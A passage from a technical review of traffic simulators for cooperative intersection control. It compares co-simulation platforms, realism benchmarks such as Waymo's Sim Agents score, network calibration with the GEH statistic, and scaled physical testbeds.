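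They conclude that a corridor is enough for meaningful evaluation, without modelling a full city. That is reasonable for testing whether two simulators stay synchronized, but it doesn't follow for traffic control. If all 100 vehicles queued in single file, they would fill five of the 150 m roads in the earlier spillback example, where one road took four minutes to fill. Five minutes of traffic this light could easily miss the effects that make a network behave differently from a single intersection.

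### Up to 256 cars with their own software

The Chattanooga test had one car outside Vissim's control, but cooperative control needs many such cars. *eCAV* (Landle, Amarnath and colleagues, 2025) ran up to 256 cars in CARLA, each with its own planning and control software. This software ran on four virtual machines, and CARLA ran on a fifth.

These 256 cars received the positions of other road users directly from CARLA, as cars in a traffic simulator do, instead of perceiving them. The largest test in which the cars processed their own camera and lidar data had 64 cars. OpenCDA, the single-threaded program on which Landle and colleagues built eCAV, handled 16.

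In eCAV, every step has two phases. First, all the cars' programs calculate their next action in parallel. CARLA then moves the cars and produces new sensor data. Several bottlenecks limit this process:

- **The slowest car.** CARLA can't start its phase until every car has finished. Suppose each car has a 1% chance of needing a slow recalculation of its route in any step. With ten cars, about one step in ten is slow. With 256 cars, 92% of the steps are.
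- **CARLA's own update.** This takes longer as cars are added, and eCAV doesn't speed it up. Landle and colleagues found that it accounted for at least half of the total time even when the cars' programs ran one after another.
- **Graphics memory.** Each car with perception needs about 1.5 GB.
- **A limit inside CARLA.** A memory leak stops CARLA from handling more than about 300 objects of the kind that includes vehicles and sensors. A car with three cameras and a lidar counts as five, so 64 cars already make 320.

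Sending data between the machines was a smaller problem. With 256 cars it took 45 milliseconds or less in 99% of cases.

Landle and colleagues report that eCAV runs 128 cars about six times as fast as OpenCDA, but they compare only the time spent running the cars' programs. If CARLA's update takes half the original time, making the other half six times as fast makes the whole simulation only 1.7 times as fast.

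A step with 64 perceiving cars took just under 800 milliseconds and covered 50 milliseconds of traffic. At that rate, an hour of traffic takes about 16 hours to simulate, or more if the measured time leaves out CARLA's update. Traffic simulators can move millions of cars in far less time, but those cars don't have to interpret images.

Running the cars in parallel barely changed how they drove. In a repeatable scenario, their positions, directions and speeds were practically the same in eCAV and OpenCDA. But neither program's traffic resembles a city's. In the scaling tests on a single machine, cars started at random places on one of CARLA's standard maps and drove around.

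The cooperative experiment was also much smaller than the scaling tests. A roadside computer grouped cars on a four-lane highway by their preferred speeds and suggested lanes to them. With four cars starting close together, the average speed was 42 km/h with these suggestions and 35 km/h when each car chose its own lane. Landle and colleagues present this as a demonstration of the platform, and it gives little evidence of how well the method would work with 256 cars.

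### Message delay and loss

The highway experiment exposed a timing problem. When Landle and colleagues forced the cars to follow waypoints from the roadside computer, the cars failed to meet their control requirements with a message delay of 51 milliseconds. At the target speed of 75 km/h, a car travels about a metre in that time, so it had already passed the place the computer had planned for. They solved this by making the computer plan further ahead.

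A fixed delay, like the one Yu and colleagues used in CARLA, is the simplest way to represent communication, but real delay and message loss depend on where the vehicles are and how many are transmitting. To calculate these effects, OpenCAMS joins a third program, OMNeT++, to SUMO and CARLA. OMNeT++ simulates messages passing through a radio network, where buildings on the map weaken the signal.

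In each OpenCAMS step, SUMO first moves the traffic. OMNeT++ then reads the new positions, places a radio transmitter at each one and works out which messages arrive and when. A separate script updates the vehicles and lights in CARLA, which simulates the sensors. SUMO waits for both to finish before moving the traffic again. If OMNeT++ needs two seconds to calculate a tenth of a second of radio traffic, simulated time stops for the other programs, so a slow computer doesn't make the simulated messages late.

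The effect on a controller depends on the age of its latest information. Suppose a car moving at 15 m/s reports its position and speed every 0.1 seconds, messages take 0.05 seconds to arrive, and 20% of them are lost. The table shows how old the information is just before the next message arrives. The last column assumes the car has been braking at 6 m/s² since its last report, while the controller predicts its position from the speed in that report.

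| Messages lost in a row | Chance, if losses are independent | Age of the information | Distance travelled at constant speed | Prediction error if the car brakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.15 s | 2.25 m | 0.07 m |
| 1 | 20% | 0.25 s | 3.75 m | 0.19 m |
| 3 | 0.8% | 0.45 s | 6.75 m | 0.61 m |
| 9 | About 1 in 2 million | 1.05 s | 15.75 m | 3.3 m |

Predicting a car's position makes up for an occasional lost message, but the error grows with the square of the time since the last message. After a second, it is large enough to matter to another car crossing close behind. A gap that long almost never happens if losses are independent, but a building on the corner can block every message until the car comes into view. A simulation that discards 20% of messages at random would not reproduce this.

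*Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026), a survey of driving systems in which vehicles share information, notes that dense traffic can also congest the radio channel, which can delay or drop safety messages. If 200 queuing cars each send ten messages a second, the channel has to handle 2,000 messages a second. A controller that lets long queues build up would then disrupt its own communication. Measuring this effect requires a simulation that joins traffic and radio. The survey recommends reporting performance for different numbers of vehicles and rates of packet loss, along with the age of the shared information and how often messages miss their deadlines.

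The test also has to cover how a car handles old information. In eCAV, a car can ignore instructions that are too old and rely on its own sensors. In a reservation system, a lost message causes a delay. A researcher could measure that delay with OpenCAMS, but Ahmad and colleagues describe the platform and its possible uses without reporting an experiment.

According to Ahmad and colleagues, Veins links SUMO to OMNeT++ but has no vehicle sensors. Veins-Carla adds sensors by replacing SUMO with CARLA, but loses SUMO's traffic models. Another system, built on the Artery communication software, has traffic models, communication and sensors. However, CARLA doesn't wait for the other simulators, so images and messages can refer to different moments.

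### Full detail for a few cars

Simulating sensors for every car in a city is impractical. eCAV ran 64 cars on four machines. Even with perfect scaling, 100,000 cars running perception would need about 6,250 such machines, and CARLA could not hold them all in one world. It is more practical to simulate a few cars fully and move the rest by simple rules. OpenCAMS allows this by having CARLA handle only the vehicles that need sensors. *DecoupleGS* (2026) does the same with images reconstructed from real scenes. One car drives from rendered camera views, and the others follow the Intelligent Driver Model and a standard lane-changing rule.

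Simulating a few cars in detail among many simple ones is a good way to test one car, but it can mislead about traffic as a whole, because the simple cars may behave differently from detailed ones. Suppose a car that relies on its own sensors hesitates at a green light, so that it follows the car ahead by three seconds instead of two. A lane with no such cars discharges 1,800 vehicles an hour. If 2% of the cars are simulated in detail, the average headway is 2.02 seconds and the flow falls by only 1%, to about 1,780. If every car had the same sensors, the flow would fall by a third, to 1,200, so the 1% figure would greatly understate the effect of imperfect perception on traffic.

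A better approach is to measure the hesitation in the detailed cars and build it into the simple ones. The researcher could then repeat the simulation with 2%, 5% and 10% of the cars simulated in detail. If the simple cars are good substitutes, the results should hardly change.

Simple traffic can also make a test car look safer than it is, even if the car itself is simulated in detail. When the test car cuts in, a rule-based driver is given its exact position and brakes at once, whereas a human driver may be looking away and another self-driving car may detect it late. Simple traffic can also make the test car look less safe than it is, because a human driver might see early that the car is about to move and make room for it, while a rule-based driver reacts only after it has moved.

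Simulating an area in full detail, instead of particular cars, creates another risk at the area's border. If CARLA's cars accelerate more slowly than SUMO's, a queue can form where cars switch simulators and look like a real bottleneck. A simple check is to move the border 200 m upstream and see whether the queue moves with it. If it does, the software is causing the queue.

For cooperative control, cars that depend on one another probably need to be simulated at the same level of detail. For example, a van may hide a cyclist from two cars approaching a crossing. If one car gets the cyclist's exact position from the traffic simulator and shares it, both cars have information that neither could have had on a real road. A few dozen cars with simulated perception would be enough to cover one busy intersection, and simpler traffic could supply realistic arrivals from the surrounding streets.

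### Several controlled cars in one generated scene

CARLA's images come from hand-built 3D models and look artificial. Newer simulators produce sensor data with neural networks, either by reconstructing a recorded street or by generating video. Most put one controlled car in each scene, but a few now support more.

The clearest example is *RealEngine* (Jiang, Song and colleagues, 2025), which reconstructs the background from recorded camera and lidar data and inserts separate 3D models of vehicles. Several cars can each run their own driving model in the same scene. At every step, the simulator renders what each car's sensors would pick up, each driving model plans a path, and all the cars move. In one turn, two cars running the same driving model meet, and one takes a wider path while the other slows to let it pass and then speeds up again.

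In RealEngine's 14 tests of this kind, the best of the four driving models avoided causing a collision in 61% of cases and the worst in 32%. These percentages are consistent with a total of 28 cars, or two per test. Jiang, Song and colleagues describe this as cooperation and interaction, but each car plans independently and exchanges no messages with the others. The tests did not include cooperative control, though the simulator could be a starting point for testing it.

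Generated video is further from this goal. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes a closed loop with one driving model, whose actions affect the images generated next. The program generates frames in batches, and all vehicles must follow fixed paths until the batch ends. With four cameras, a batch has 16 frames, which last just over half a second at 30 frames a second. A car at 15 m/s travels 8 m in that time and can't respond to anything new. Four cameras also needed four high-end GPUs to run faster than real time, so each additional car would be expensive.

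A more basic problem is that running the program separately for each car could produce videos that contradict each other. Meng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *CoDrive* that a pedestrian can appear in one car's view and not in the other's. Their model generates the views of two cars together, and the cameras share one set of coordinates. But the cars follow paths given in advance, so this is not yet a closed-loop test. *ShareVerse* (2026) also generates matching views for several vehicles, but leaves real-time, highly dynamic interaction to future work.

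None of these systems simulates trips across a city. Joining one to a traffic simulator would require realistic images of every street a car might take, but reconstructions become unreliable away from the route the recording vehicle drove. A car that left that route to avoid a queue could soon reach blurred or missing scenery.

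## How closely simulated traffic matches recorded traffic

Realistic scenery is of little use if the cars in it don't drive like real ones. Researchers compare simulated traffic with recordings of single vehicles, short scenes with many road users, and whole road networks. A simulator can match one kind of recording well and another badly.

### Single vehicles

To fit a car-following model to a recorded driver, researchers replay the recorded motion of the car in front and let the model drive the follower. They adjust the model's parameters until the simulated follower stays close to the recorded one. They often measure the remaining error as the average distance between the simulated and recorded positions.

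A close fit can still leave important parameters uncertain. In the earlier example of the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a standstill gap of 2 m and a headway of 1.5 seconds gave a desired gap of 17 m at 10 m/s. A standstill gap of 4 m and a headway of 1.3 seconds also give 17 m, so the two drivers would look the same in a recording made at a steady 10 m/s. But with cars 5 m long, a 150 m road holds 21 stationary cars with 2 m gaps and only 16 with 4 m gaps. A simulation with the wrong pair would get spillback wrong even with zero car-following error on that recording.

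Gap acceptance has a similar problem. If a left-turning driver refuses a gap of four seconds and takes one of six, the driver's threshold could be anywhere in between. When oncoming cars arrive at random, a standard formula gives the number of cars that can turn as

$$c = \frac{q\,e^{-q t_c}}{1-e^{-q t_f}}$$

where $q$ is the oncoming flow, $t_c$ the shortest gap that drivers accept and $t_f$ the time between two cars that use the same gap. With 600 oncoming cars an hour and $t_f$ = 3 seconds, a threshold of four seconds lets about 780 cars an hour turn, and a threshold of six seconds only 560.

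Some newer models build the IDM into a neural network, which learns the part of a driver's behaviour that the equation misses. Rahmani and colleagues report that such networks predict car following much better than either the IDM or an ordinary neural network, particularly when training data is scarce. These models are mostly limited to car following, so they don't help with the left turn.

*Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (Liang, 2025) tested SUMO's driving rules together by converting Waymo's recorded scenes into SUMO networks and simulating each scene 32 times. SUMO's closest attempts were on average 5.8 m from the recorded paths over eight seconds, compared with 1.5 m for SMART, a learned model that predicts each road user's next short movement much as a language model predicts the next word.

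Part of SUMO's error comes from guessed routes rather than from how its cars follow each other. Waymo's data don't include routes, so Liang's program guessed them, with a preference for main roads. A car that turned left in the recording might go straight in SUMO and end up far from its recorded position, even if it drove naturally.

### How the Waymo challenge scores realism

The distance from a recorded path is a poor measure of realism, because the same driver could reasonably have done something else. The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a public benchmark, uses a statistical comparison instead. According to Waymo's *Sim Agents*, it works as follows:

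1. The simulator receives a map and one second of recorded movement.
2. It generates 32 versions of the next eight seconds for every car, cyclist and pedestrian in the scene. Road users who arrive later are left out.
3. The scoring program calculates ten measures for each road user. Four describe motion, such as speed and acceleration. Three describe interactions (collisions, distance to the nearest road user and time to collision), and three describe whether road users stay on the road and obey traffic lights.
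4. For each measure, it makes a histogram of the simulated values and looks up how probable the recorded values are.
5. It combines the results into a weighted average between 0 and 1.

Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues (2026), in *RLFTSim*, write the score as

$$\text{score} = \sum_{d} w_d \left[\prod_{(a,t)\in V} \hat P_{d,a}\!\left(k^*_{d,a,t}\right)\right]^{1/|V|}$$

where $w_d$ is the weight of measure $d$, and $k^*_{d,a,t}$ is the histogram bin that contains the recorded value for road user $a$ at time $t$. $\hat P_{d,a}$ is the share of simulated values in that bin, and $V$ is the set of all road users and moments that count. The expression in square brackets, with its exponent, is a geometric mean of the probabilities. Published results fit weights of 20% for motion, 45% for interactions and 35% for the map.

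The histogram in this formula pools all the moments of a road user's movement. Suppose a recorded car stands at a light for four seconds and then drives at 10 m/s for four seconds. If all 32 simulated versions copy it exactly, half of the simulated speeds fall in the 0 m/s bin and half in the 10 m/s bin. Every recorded moment then has a probability of 0.5, so even this perfect copy gets a speed score of 0.5. This is why the recorded movements themselves don't score 1. *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2026) reports a score of 0.833 for them.

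A simulator in which the car drove for four seconds and then waited for four would also get a speed score of 0.5. Other measures might reveal the mistake, but pooling makes the speed score less sensitive to timing, which intersection control is meant to change.

### Current scores

Waymo added the traffic-light measure in 2025. Ahmadi and colleagues recalculated older results under the 2025 rules, assuming that those models never ran a red light. The table combines their figures with the 2024 results that Liang lists.

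| Simulator | Type | Score, 2024 rules | Score, 2025 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUMO | Hand-written rules | 0.653 | – |
| TrafficBots v1.5 | Learned | 0.699 | 0.717 |
| VBD | Learned, diffusion model | 0.720 | 0.738 |
| GUMP | Learned | 0.743 | 0.760 |
| BehaviorGPT | Learned, predicts the next movement | 0.747 | 0.764 |
| SMART, 8 million parameters | Learned, predicts the next movement | 0.751 | – |
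| RLFTSim | SMART with extra training by reinforcement learning | – | 0.787 |

For the four models scored under both the old and new rules, the change alone raised scores by 0.016 to 0.018. RLFTSim, which had the highest score in Ahmadi and colleagues' comparison in May 2026, led the runner-up by only 0.0006, so scores from different years can't be used to rank simulators. A similar adjustment for the change of rules would put SUMO at about 0.67. Waymo's *Challenges* announces no formal competition for 2026, but the leaderboards remain open.

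Liang points out that SUMO reaches 87% of SMART's score with fewer than 100 adjustable parameters. That percentage overstates how close SUMO comes to SMART, because a simulator that moves everyone at constant velocity already scores 0.40 in Lu and colleagues' table. SUMO's improvement over that baseline is roughly 70% of SMART's. Interactions account for the largest share of the gap between SUMO and SMART, about 0.04 of the 0.10.

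Small differences between top scores are harder to interpret. In the blog post *Human behavior modeling in naturalistic driving*, Cornelisse, a researcher in the field, says it is hard to tell how much better 0.78 is than 0.76. RLFTSim's extra training raised its score by only 0.004 over the version of SMART it started from. That training also used the realism score as the reward, so a higher score is weaker evidence of better driving than it would be for a model not trained on it. Ahmadi and colleagues themselves warn that scores may be levelling off partly because the measure is inadequate.

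### What a high score can hide

A model can score higher for matching recorded traffic and still crash more often. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), a small version of SMART trained on 52 days of human driving scored 0.755. Models trained mainly by driving against copies of themselves, with some human data to keep them close to human driving, scored 0.725. Yet SMART had more collisions and completed fewer of its tasks. Collisions are only one of the ten measures in the score, so more lifelike speeds and accelerations can offset them.

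The score also covers only the road users that Waymo selects for evaluation. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) adds a test of every moving road user, which better shows whether the whole scene is safe and obeys the rules.

In longer runs, a simulator can score higher because its streets empty, without the cars that would have queued at intersections. *Long-term Traffic Simulation via Structured Autoregressive Modeling* (2026) notes that simulators which add no new vehicles have lower traffic density, so there are fewer situations in which cars must negotiate or could collide. This raises the simulators' interaction and safety scores.

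A more basic limitation is that the recordings only show how people reacted to the traffic around them at the time. Rahmani and colleagues distinguish between matching the statistics of real traffic and reacting plausibly when a car does something that nobody recorded. Waymo requires entrants to keep the model of the surrounding traffic separate from the model of the self-driving car, so that the traffic model could in principle be used with new driving software. But Waymo still scores the result against a recording in which the old software drove. To test cooperative control, simulated human drivers must react plausibly to new behaviour, for example when the car ahead slows down 200 m before a green light. A high score doesn't show that a simulator gets those reactions right.

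### The same scenes in different simulators

Liang also ran SUMO and two learned simulators for 60 seconds on Waymo scenes, long enough for small errors to accumulate.

| Simulator | Collision rate | Off-road rate |
|---|---|---|
| SUMO | 0.47% | 0.73% |
| SMART | 0.35% | 2.06% |
| TrafficBots v1.5 | 25.07% | 15.26% |

TrafficBots beat SUMO by 0.046 on the eight-second benchmark, but after a minute its collision rate was 53 times SUMO's. Someone choosing between the two for a signal study based on the eight-second scores would therefore have picked the wrong one.

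SMART stayed stable by comparison, but its average doesn't reflect a failure at one large signalised intersection, where left-turning cars didn't give way to oncoming traffic and several collided within four seconds. If the baseline traffic behaved like that, a simulated benefit from coordinating left turns would be weak evidence of a real one.

Even the low simulated collision rates are far above real ones, as they also were at the 14 connected intersections in Colorado Springs. If 0.47% is the share of road users that collide within a minute, someone driving an hour a day in SUMO's version of these scenes would collide every three or four days.

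The score of 0.653 reflects both SUMO and a particular conversion program, and a better program might raise it. SUMO can't represent a car parked at the roadside unless the map includes a parking area, and it would have sent a car that had stopped just past the stop line straight into the intersection. Liang compensated by adding rules to keep such cars still. But the benchmark provides traffic-light states for only the first second, and Liang held each light at its last known state for the rest of the run, so a driver who got a green light after three seconds in the recording would have kept waiting in SUMO.

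Another way to compare simulators is to keep the tested driver the same and change the traffic around it. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) tests five driving planners this way in four kinds of traffic: cars that follow the IDM, cars driven by SMART, cars driven by a reinforcement learning policy, and an "expert" setting. The same design would suit cooperative control. If a controller cut delay by 15% among IDM drivers and by 3% among SMART drivers, most of its benefit would depend on how the other cars drove. A controller that outperformed the alternatives in all four kinds of traffic would be much more convincing, even if its lead varied.

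### Matching rare events at one site

Researchers at the University of Michigan designed NeuralNDE, a traffic model published in 2023, to reproduce how often crashes and near misses happen in real traffic, as well as ordinary speeds and gaps. They trained it on recordings of real traffic, including a busy roundabout in Ann Arbor. TeraSim, from the same university, builds on SUMO to simulate rare dangerous events in larger road networks.

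Checking crash rates takes a lot of data. Suppose one vehicle in 100,000 crashes while crossing an intersection. A recording of a million crossings would contain about ten crashes, and chance would make that number vary by about a third. A researcher can collect that much data at one roundabout with permanent cameras, but not at every intersection in a city. When researchers apply a model to sites without such recordings, its crash rates there are unchecked predictions.

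### Calibrating a network to counts

Researchers rarely have recordings of every vehicle in a whole network. They usually have counts from detectors in the road and travel times on some routes. To calibrate the simulation, they adjust the demand, the routes and the driving parameters until the simulated counts and travel times are close to the observed ones. They should then validate it against observations they didn't use for calibration, such as counts from another day.

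The usual measure for counts is the GEH statistic, named after the initials of its inventor, Geoffrey E. Havers:

$$\text{GEH} = \sqrt{\frac{2(M-C)^2}{M+C}}$$

where $M$ is the simulated flow and $C$ the counted flow, both in vehicles per hour. If the simulation has 1,000 vehicles an hour on a road where a detector counted 900, the statistic is √(2 × 100² / 1,900) ≈ 3.2. A common guideline accepts a model if at least 85% of the counted roads have a value below 5, so this road passes.

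The formula allows larger percentage errors on quiet roads. A simulated flow of 100 against a count of 60 gives 4.5 and passes, although it is 67% too high. On a road with a count of 3,700, a simulated flow of 4,000 gives 4.8, and an error much above 8% would fail. That allowance is reasonable for planning a main road, but less so for studying a side street whose few cars have to find gaps in traffic.

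The GEH statistic uses vehicles per hour, so entering 15-minute counts without converting them gives a lower value, which wrongly suggests a closer match. For example, 250 simulated and 225 counted vehicles in 15 minutes give 1.6 instead of the 3.2 given by the equivalent hourly volumes of 1,000 and 900.

An error can also change the outcome even when the value is acceptable. Suppose the road with 900 real cars an hour leads to a signal that can pass 950. No lasting queue forms on the real road, but in the simulation 1,000 cars arrive each hour, so the queue grows by 50 cars an hour. A controller that raised the signal's capacity to 1,000 would stop the queue from growing and appear to solve a problem that the real road doesn't have.

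### Wrong routes and queues behind correct counts

A simulation can match every recorded traffic count and still send cars along the wrong routes. Suppose roads A and B each bring 500 cars an hour onto a shared road, which then splits into roads C and D, each carrying 500 cars an hour. In the recorded traffic, all cars from A go to C and all cars from B go to D. In the simulation, all cars from A go to D and all cars from B go to C. The counts on all five roads are the same in both cases, so the GEH statistic is zero on every road. But if A joins on the left and C leaves on the left, with B and D on the right, the recorded cars don't need to change lanes, while every simulated car has to cross to the other side.

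A city divided into 200 zones has about 40,000 pairs of origins and destinations, but detectors on 500 roads supply only 500 counts for each period, so a huge number of trip patterns can match the counts. Modellers choose one that stays close to an earlier estimate of travel demand, so errors in that estimate can remain after calibration. When they do, a change in traffic control affects the wrong drivers in the simulation.

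A simulator can also match recorded vehicle counts but get the queues wrong, because flow is density times speed. On a 150 m road, a flow of 720 cars an hour could be light traffic at 15 m/s, with two cars on the road at any moment, or a queue moving at 2 m/s, with 15 cars. A detector would count 720 cars an hour in both cases, but a driver would take 10 seconds to cover the road in light traffic and 75 seconds in the queue.

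Travel times distinguish these two cases, so a calibration should include them. However, the total travel time for a corridor is not enough to locate the delay. A 60-second delay at one intersection produces the same total as 20-second delays at three, yet a new controller at the first intersection would have very different effects depending on which pattern was present. Measured queue lengths, or travel times for each block, would locate the delay.

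### The Zürich model

A 2026 model of Zürich by Rimoldi and colleagues simulates the evening peak, from 16:00 to 21:00, in SUMO. The network has almost 15,000 roads and about 7,000 intersections, more than 800 of them with controllable traffic lights, and carries more than 170,000 vehicles. The simulation builds on a digital model of the city by the company Transcality and uses demand estimated from the city's detectors. Vehicles periodically recalculate their routes to account for congestion.

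Rimoldi and colleagues used the model to test a signal controller that learns from recorded data how green times affect traffic density in each district. It controlled the 47 traffic lights that the city uses to regulate traffic. Average travel time was 37.1 minutes, 18% less than the 45.2 minutes with fixed timings. Another controller, which used an explicit model of flows between districts, reduced it to 38.5 minutes.

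The study by Rimoldi and colleagues is strong evidence that researchers can run a controller in closed loop on a city-sized network with spillback and changing routes. It is much weaker evidence of how many minutes drivers in Zürich would save, because the study doesn't compare the simulated flows or travel times with measured ones. In the baseline, the average vehicle stands still for 28 of its 45 minutes, which is a lot given that the data come from a day of average congestion. Measured travel times would show whether this is realistic. If the baseline has too much congestion, the controller has more to remove than it would in the real city.

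The baseline also runs all signals on fixed cycles from the SUMO configuration. The city already uses those 47 lights to manage traffic, so the gain over its current control might be smaller. The controller is also given the coming demand, which a real one would have to forecast. Rimoldi and colleagues list a single random seed for the Zürich runs. The 18% reduction may well hold with other seeds, but the minute-and-a-half lead over the rival controller is less certain.

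The same controller reduced average travel time by 9% on an artificial grid with 64 intersections, about half the reduction in Zürich, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The averages cover only completed trips, and the grid locked up under fixed signals, so only 4,636 of its 6,149 vehicles finished, compared with 5,642 under the new controller. The fixed-signal average therefore omits the drivers who were delayed most. In Zürich, the number of completed trips differed by less than 1%, so comparing the averages is much fairer.

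### Drone recordings of many intersections

Drones can supply what counts lack, because they record the path of every visible vehicle. Rahmani and colleagues list several public datasets.

| Dataset | Place | Coverage | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| inD | Germany | Four intersections | 10 hours, 11,500 road users |
| rounD | Germany | Three roundabouts | 6 hours, 13,000 road users |
| INTERACTION | United States, China, Germany | Intersections, roundabouts and highways | 16.5 hours, over 40,000 paths |
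| pNEUMA | Athens | A large street network in the congested centre | 12.5 hours, about 500,000 paths |

The German inD recordings are well suited to fitting gap acceptance, since they include both the gaps that drivers accepted and those they refused. But the four recorded sites are separate, so the data can't show how traffic at one intersection affects the next.

pNEUMA is more useful for testing networks. A team flew ten drones over central Athens on five days and recorded cars, taxis, buses, trucks and motorcycles 25 times a second. From such data, a researcher can measure turning shares, queue lengths and the bunches in which vehicles travel from one signal to the next. A simulation could be calibrated on four of the days and tested on the fifth, with separate checks of counts, block-by-block travel times and queues. A model that matched all of these would be much harder to dismiss than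 one that matched only counts.

The drone recordings still cover only a limited area. A vehicle that drives into it has already chosen part of its route, and the recordings don't show what it would have done if a street outside the area had become faster. Half a million paths are also too few to check crash rates. If there were one crash per 100,000 crossings and each path crossed, say, five intersections, the recordings would contain about 25 crashes. Driving in Athens, which has many motorcycles, may also differ from driving in a city with wide streets and few motorcycles. Rahmani and colleagues warn more generally that the main driving datasets come from a few cities in the United States and Europe, plus Singapore.

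### Scale, realism and control

Rahmani and colleagues describe a "trilemma" between scale, realism and controllability, and they know of no method that satisfactorily achieves all three. Controllability is the ability to make simulated drivers behave in a chosen way, for example more aggressively.

SUMO handled more than 170,000 vehicles in Zürich but trails the learned models on Waymo's realism score. Those models earned their high scores on scenes with at most 128 road users and eight seconds of driving. In 60-second runs, SUMO kept its cars on the road more reliably than either learned simulator. For a study of a two-hour rush hour, that stability may matter more than lifelike acceleration.

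On Waymo's score, the faster learned models, which predict one movement after another, are ahead of diffusion models. SMART-based models reach 0.78 to 0.79 under the 2025 rules, compared with 0.738 for the diffusion model VBD, and they also have higher interaction scores. These results don't fit the survey by Rahmani and colleagues, which gives diffusion models as an example of realistic but computationally demanding simulators and says that the faster models may lose diversity or quality of interaction. Speed therefore doesn't seem to limit a learned model's realism, at least over eight seconds.

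The evidence that realism conflicts with control is mixed. Ahmadi and colleagues trained RLFTSim to send road users to chosen destinations. The share that missed their destination fell from 16.6% to 9.2%, while the realism score fell only from 0.7830 to 0.7819. However, the destinations in this test were where the real road users went, so steering simulated ones there should reduce realism very little. In separate tests with other manoeuvres, the trained versions also reached their goals more often than the original.

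Lu and colleagues attempted the harder task of simulating traffic with adjustable preferences for speed, acceleration, safety and staying on the road. Their model scored 0.7145, well below the leaders. They attribute the gap mainly to errors that build up over the eight simulated seconds, and not to the controls, so it isn't clear how much the controls reduce realism. But controls can make traffic unrealistic. When an early version was set to favour lower speeds, it left 76% of the road users practically stationary. The final version kept 95% of the recorded speed. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, "aggressive" cars generally drove faster and overtook more, but some cars didn't behave as instructed.

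The trilemma is therefore a fair description of today's simulators but not an established law. Rahmani and colleagues suggest using detailed models for complex interactions and simple rules for routine driving. For intersection control, that could mean using a learned driver model near the stop line and IDM between intersections. The border between the models could then create false queues, as it can when two simulators are joined.

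UN guidelines for validating automated driving systems also treat realism as dependent on the simulator's use. They call for developers to assess a simulation's capability, accuracy, correctness, usability and fitness for purpose. If a company showed that a simulator reproduces its car's braking distance to within a few centimetres, the simulator would be credible for an emergency-braking test. To use the same simulator as evidence that reservations shorten queues across a district, the company would also have to show that the simulated queues match real ones.

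## Tests with real vehicles and failures of operating fleets

Comparing a simulator with recorded traffic shows how well it reproduces the way people drive today, but cars under cooperative control would drive differently, and no recording covers that behavior. Researchers therefore also test their controllers in physical cars, usually starting with miniature ones.

### A city at 1:25 scale

Cornell University's scaled city has 70 robotic cars on a floor of about 37 m². Motion-capture cameras measure each car's position, and a central computer plans each car's path and sends it to a small computer on board. Tzortzoglou and Malikopoulos list intersections without signals, merging and driving in close groups among the possible experiments. Messages take time to arrive, measured positions are slightly wrong, and the cars don't follow their paths exactly, all of which a pure simulation can leave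 out.

Enlarged 25 times, the floor would be a square about 150 m on each side, roughly one city block. Seventy cars are plenty for testing a coordinated crossing, but a road network the size of one block has no long trips and little choice of route.

A scale model preserves some quantities and distorts others. The table assumes that time is not scaled, so speeds shrink along with lengths, and that the tyres of both cars allow braking at 8 m/s².

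| | Real car | 1:25 model | Model value enlarged 25 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 10 m/s | 0.4 m/s | 10 m/s |
| Distance covered during a message delay of 0.1 s | 1 m | 4 cm | 1 m |
| Shortest stopping distance | 6.25 m | 1 cm | 25 cm |

Scale models reproduce the effect of message delay well, because during the delay a model covers the same share of its following distance as a real car would. Their braking is unrealistic, since they can stop almost on the spot. Researchers can limit the braking in software, but the limit is then an assumption, as it is in a simulator. Measurement errors are also multiplied by the scale, so a position error of 1 cm on the laboratory floor corresponds to 25 cm on a street.

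The laboratory also makes sensing and communication easier than they are outdoors. The central computer gets every position from the cameras, so a parked van can't hide a cyclist from it. All the cars are in one room, so no buildings block the radio signal.

### One roundabout, virtual and physical

The same laboratory has a virtual copy of the scaled city, which Zayas, Beaver and colleagues (2021) describe in *A Digital Smart City for Emerging Mobility Systems*. They built it in a game engine and gave its vehicles the dynamics of full-size cars. The central computer receives positions in the same format from both versions, so the same program can control the vehicles in either.

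They ran one experiment in both. Six cars approached a single-lane roundabout, three from the north and three from the east, timed so that the two groups would meet at the merging point, where the northern cars had to give way. All six followed the Intelligent Driver Model, and the program represented the yield sign as a stationary car that was present whenever an eastern car was near the merging point.

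In both versions, the first northern car stopped at about the same place and a queue began to form behind it. In the virtual version, the first car found a gap after about two seconds and merged between the eastern cars. The physical car could not merge, and all three northern cars waited until the three eastern cars had passed. Neither version had any collisions, though the physical cars' speeds were less smooth.

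Zayas and colleagues attribute the missed gap to delays, noise and disturbances in the physical experiment. This is plausible, but the two versions also differed in their vehicle dynamics, so the comparison can't separate the causes. Adding a measured delay to the virtual version would test the explanation. Zayas and colleagues also conclude that their control framework doesn't depend on the dynamics of individual vehicles. The experiment supports this for car-following without collisions, but the cars passed through the roundabout in a different order in the two versions.

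Missed gaps reduce a turn's capacity when they happen repeatedly. In the earlier gap-acceptance formula, with 600 oncoming cars an hour, raising the shortest acceptable gap from 4 to 4.5 seconds cuts the number of cars that can turn from about 780 an hour to 720. If real vehicles needed gaps half a second longer than simulated ones do, a simulation would overstate the turn's capacity by about 9%, which is more than some of the gains researchers hope to measure.

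The roundabout experiment used simulated human driving, so it didn't test cooperation. This kind of test is still useful because running the same program in both versions shows where the simulation overestimates its performance.

### A physical car in virtual traffic

A vehicle-in-the-loop test puts a physical car into a simulated scene. Zhang, Badakis and colleagues (2025), in *A Vehicle-in-the-Loop Simulator with AI-Powered Digital Twins*, did this with 1:10 cars in a laboratory measuring 7 by 3 m. The virtual scene is a neighbourhood of 70 by 30 m with two T-junctions and five pedestrian crossings. One cycle works as follows:

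1. The simulator calculates what the car's virtual sensors would detect, such as a pedestrian or a red light, and sends the result to the car.
2. The car's controller chooses a speed and a steering angle.
3. The physical car moves across the laboratory floor.
4. Motion-capture cameras measure its new position, and the simulator moves its virtual counterpart to match.

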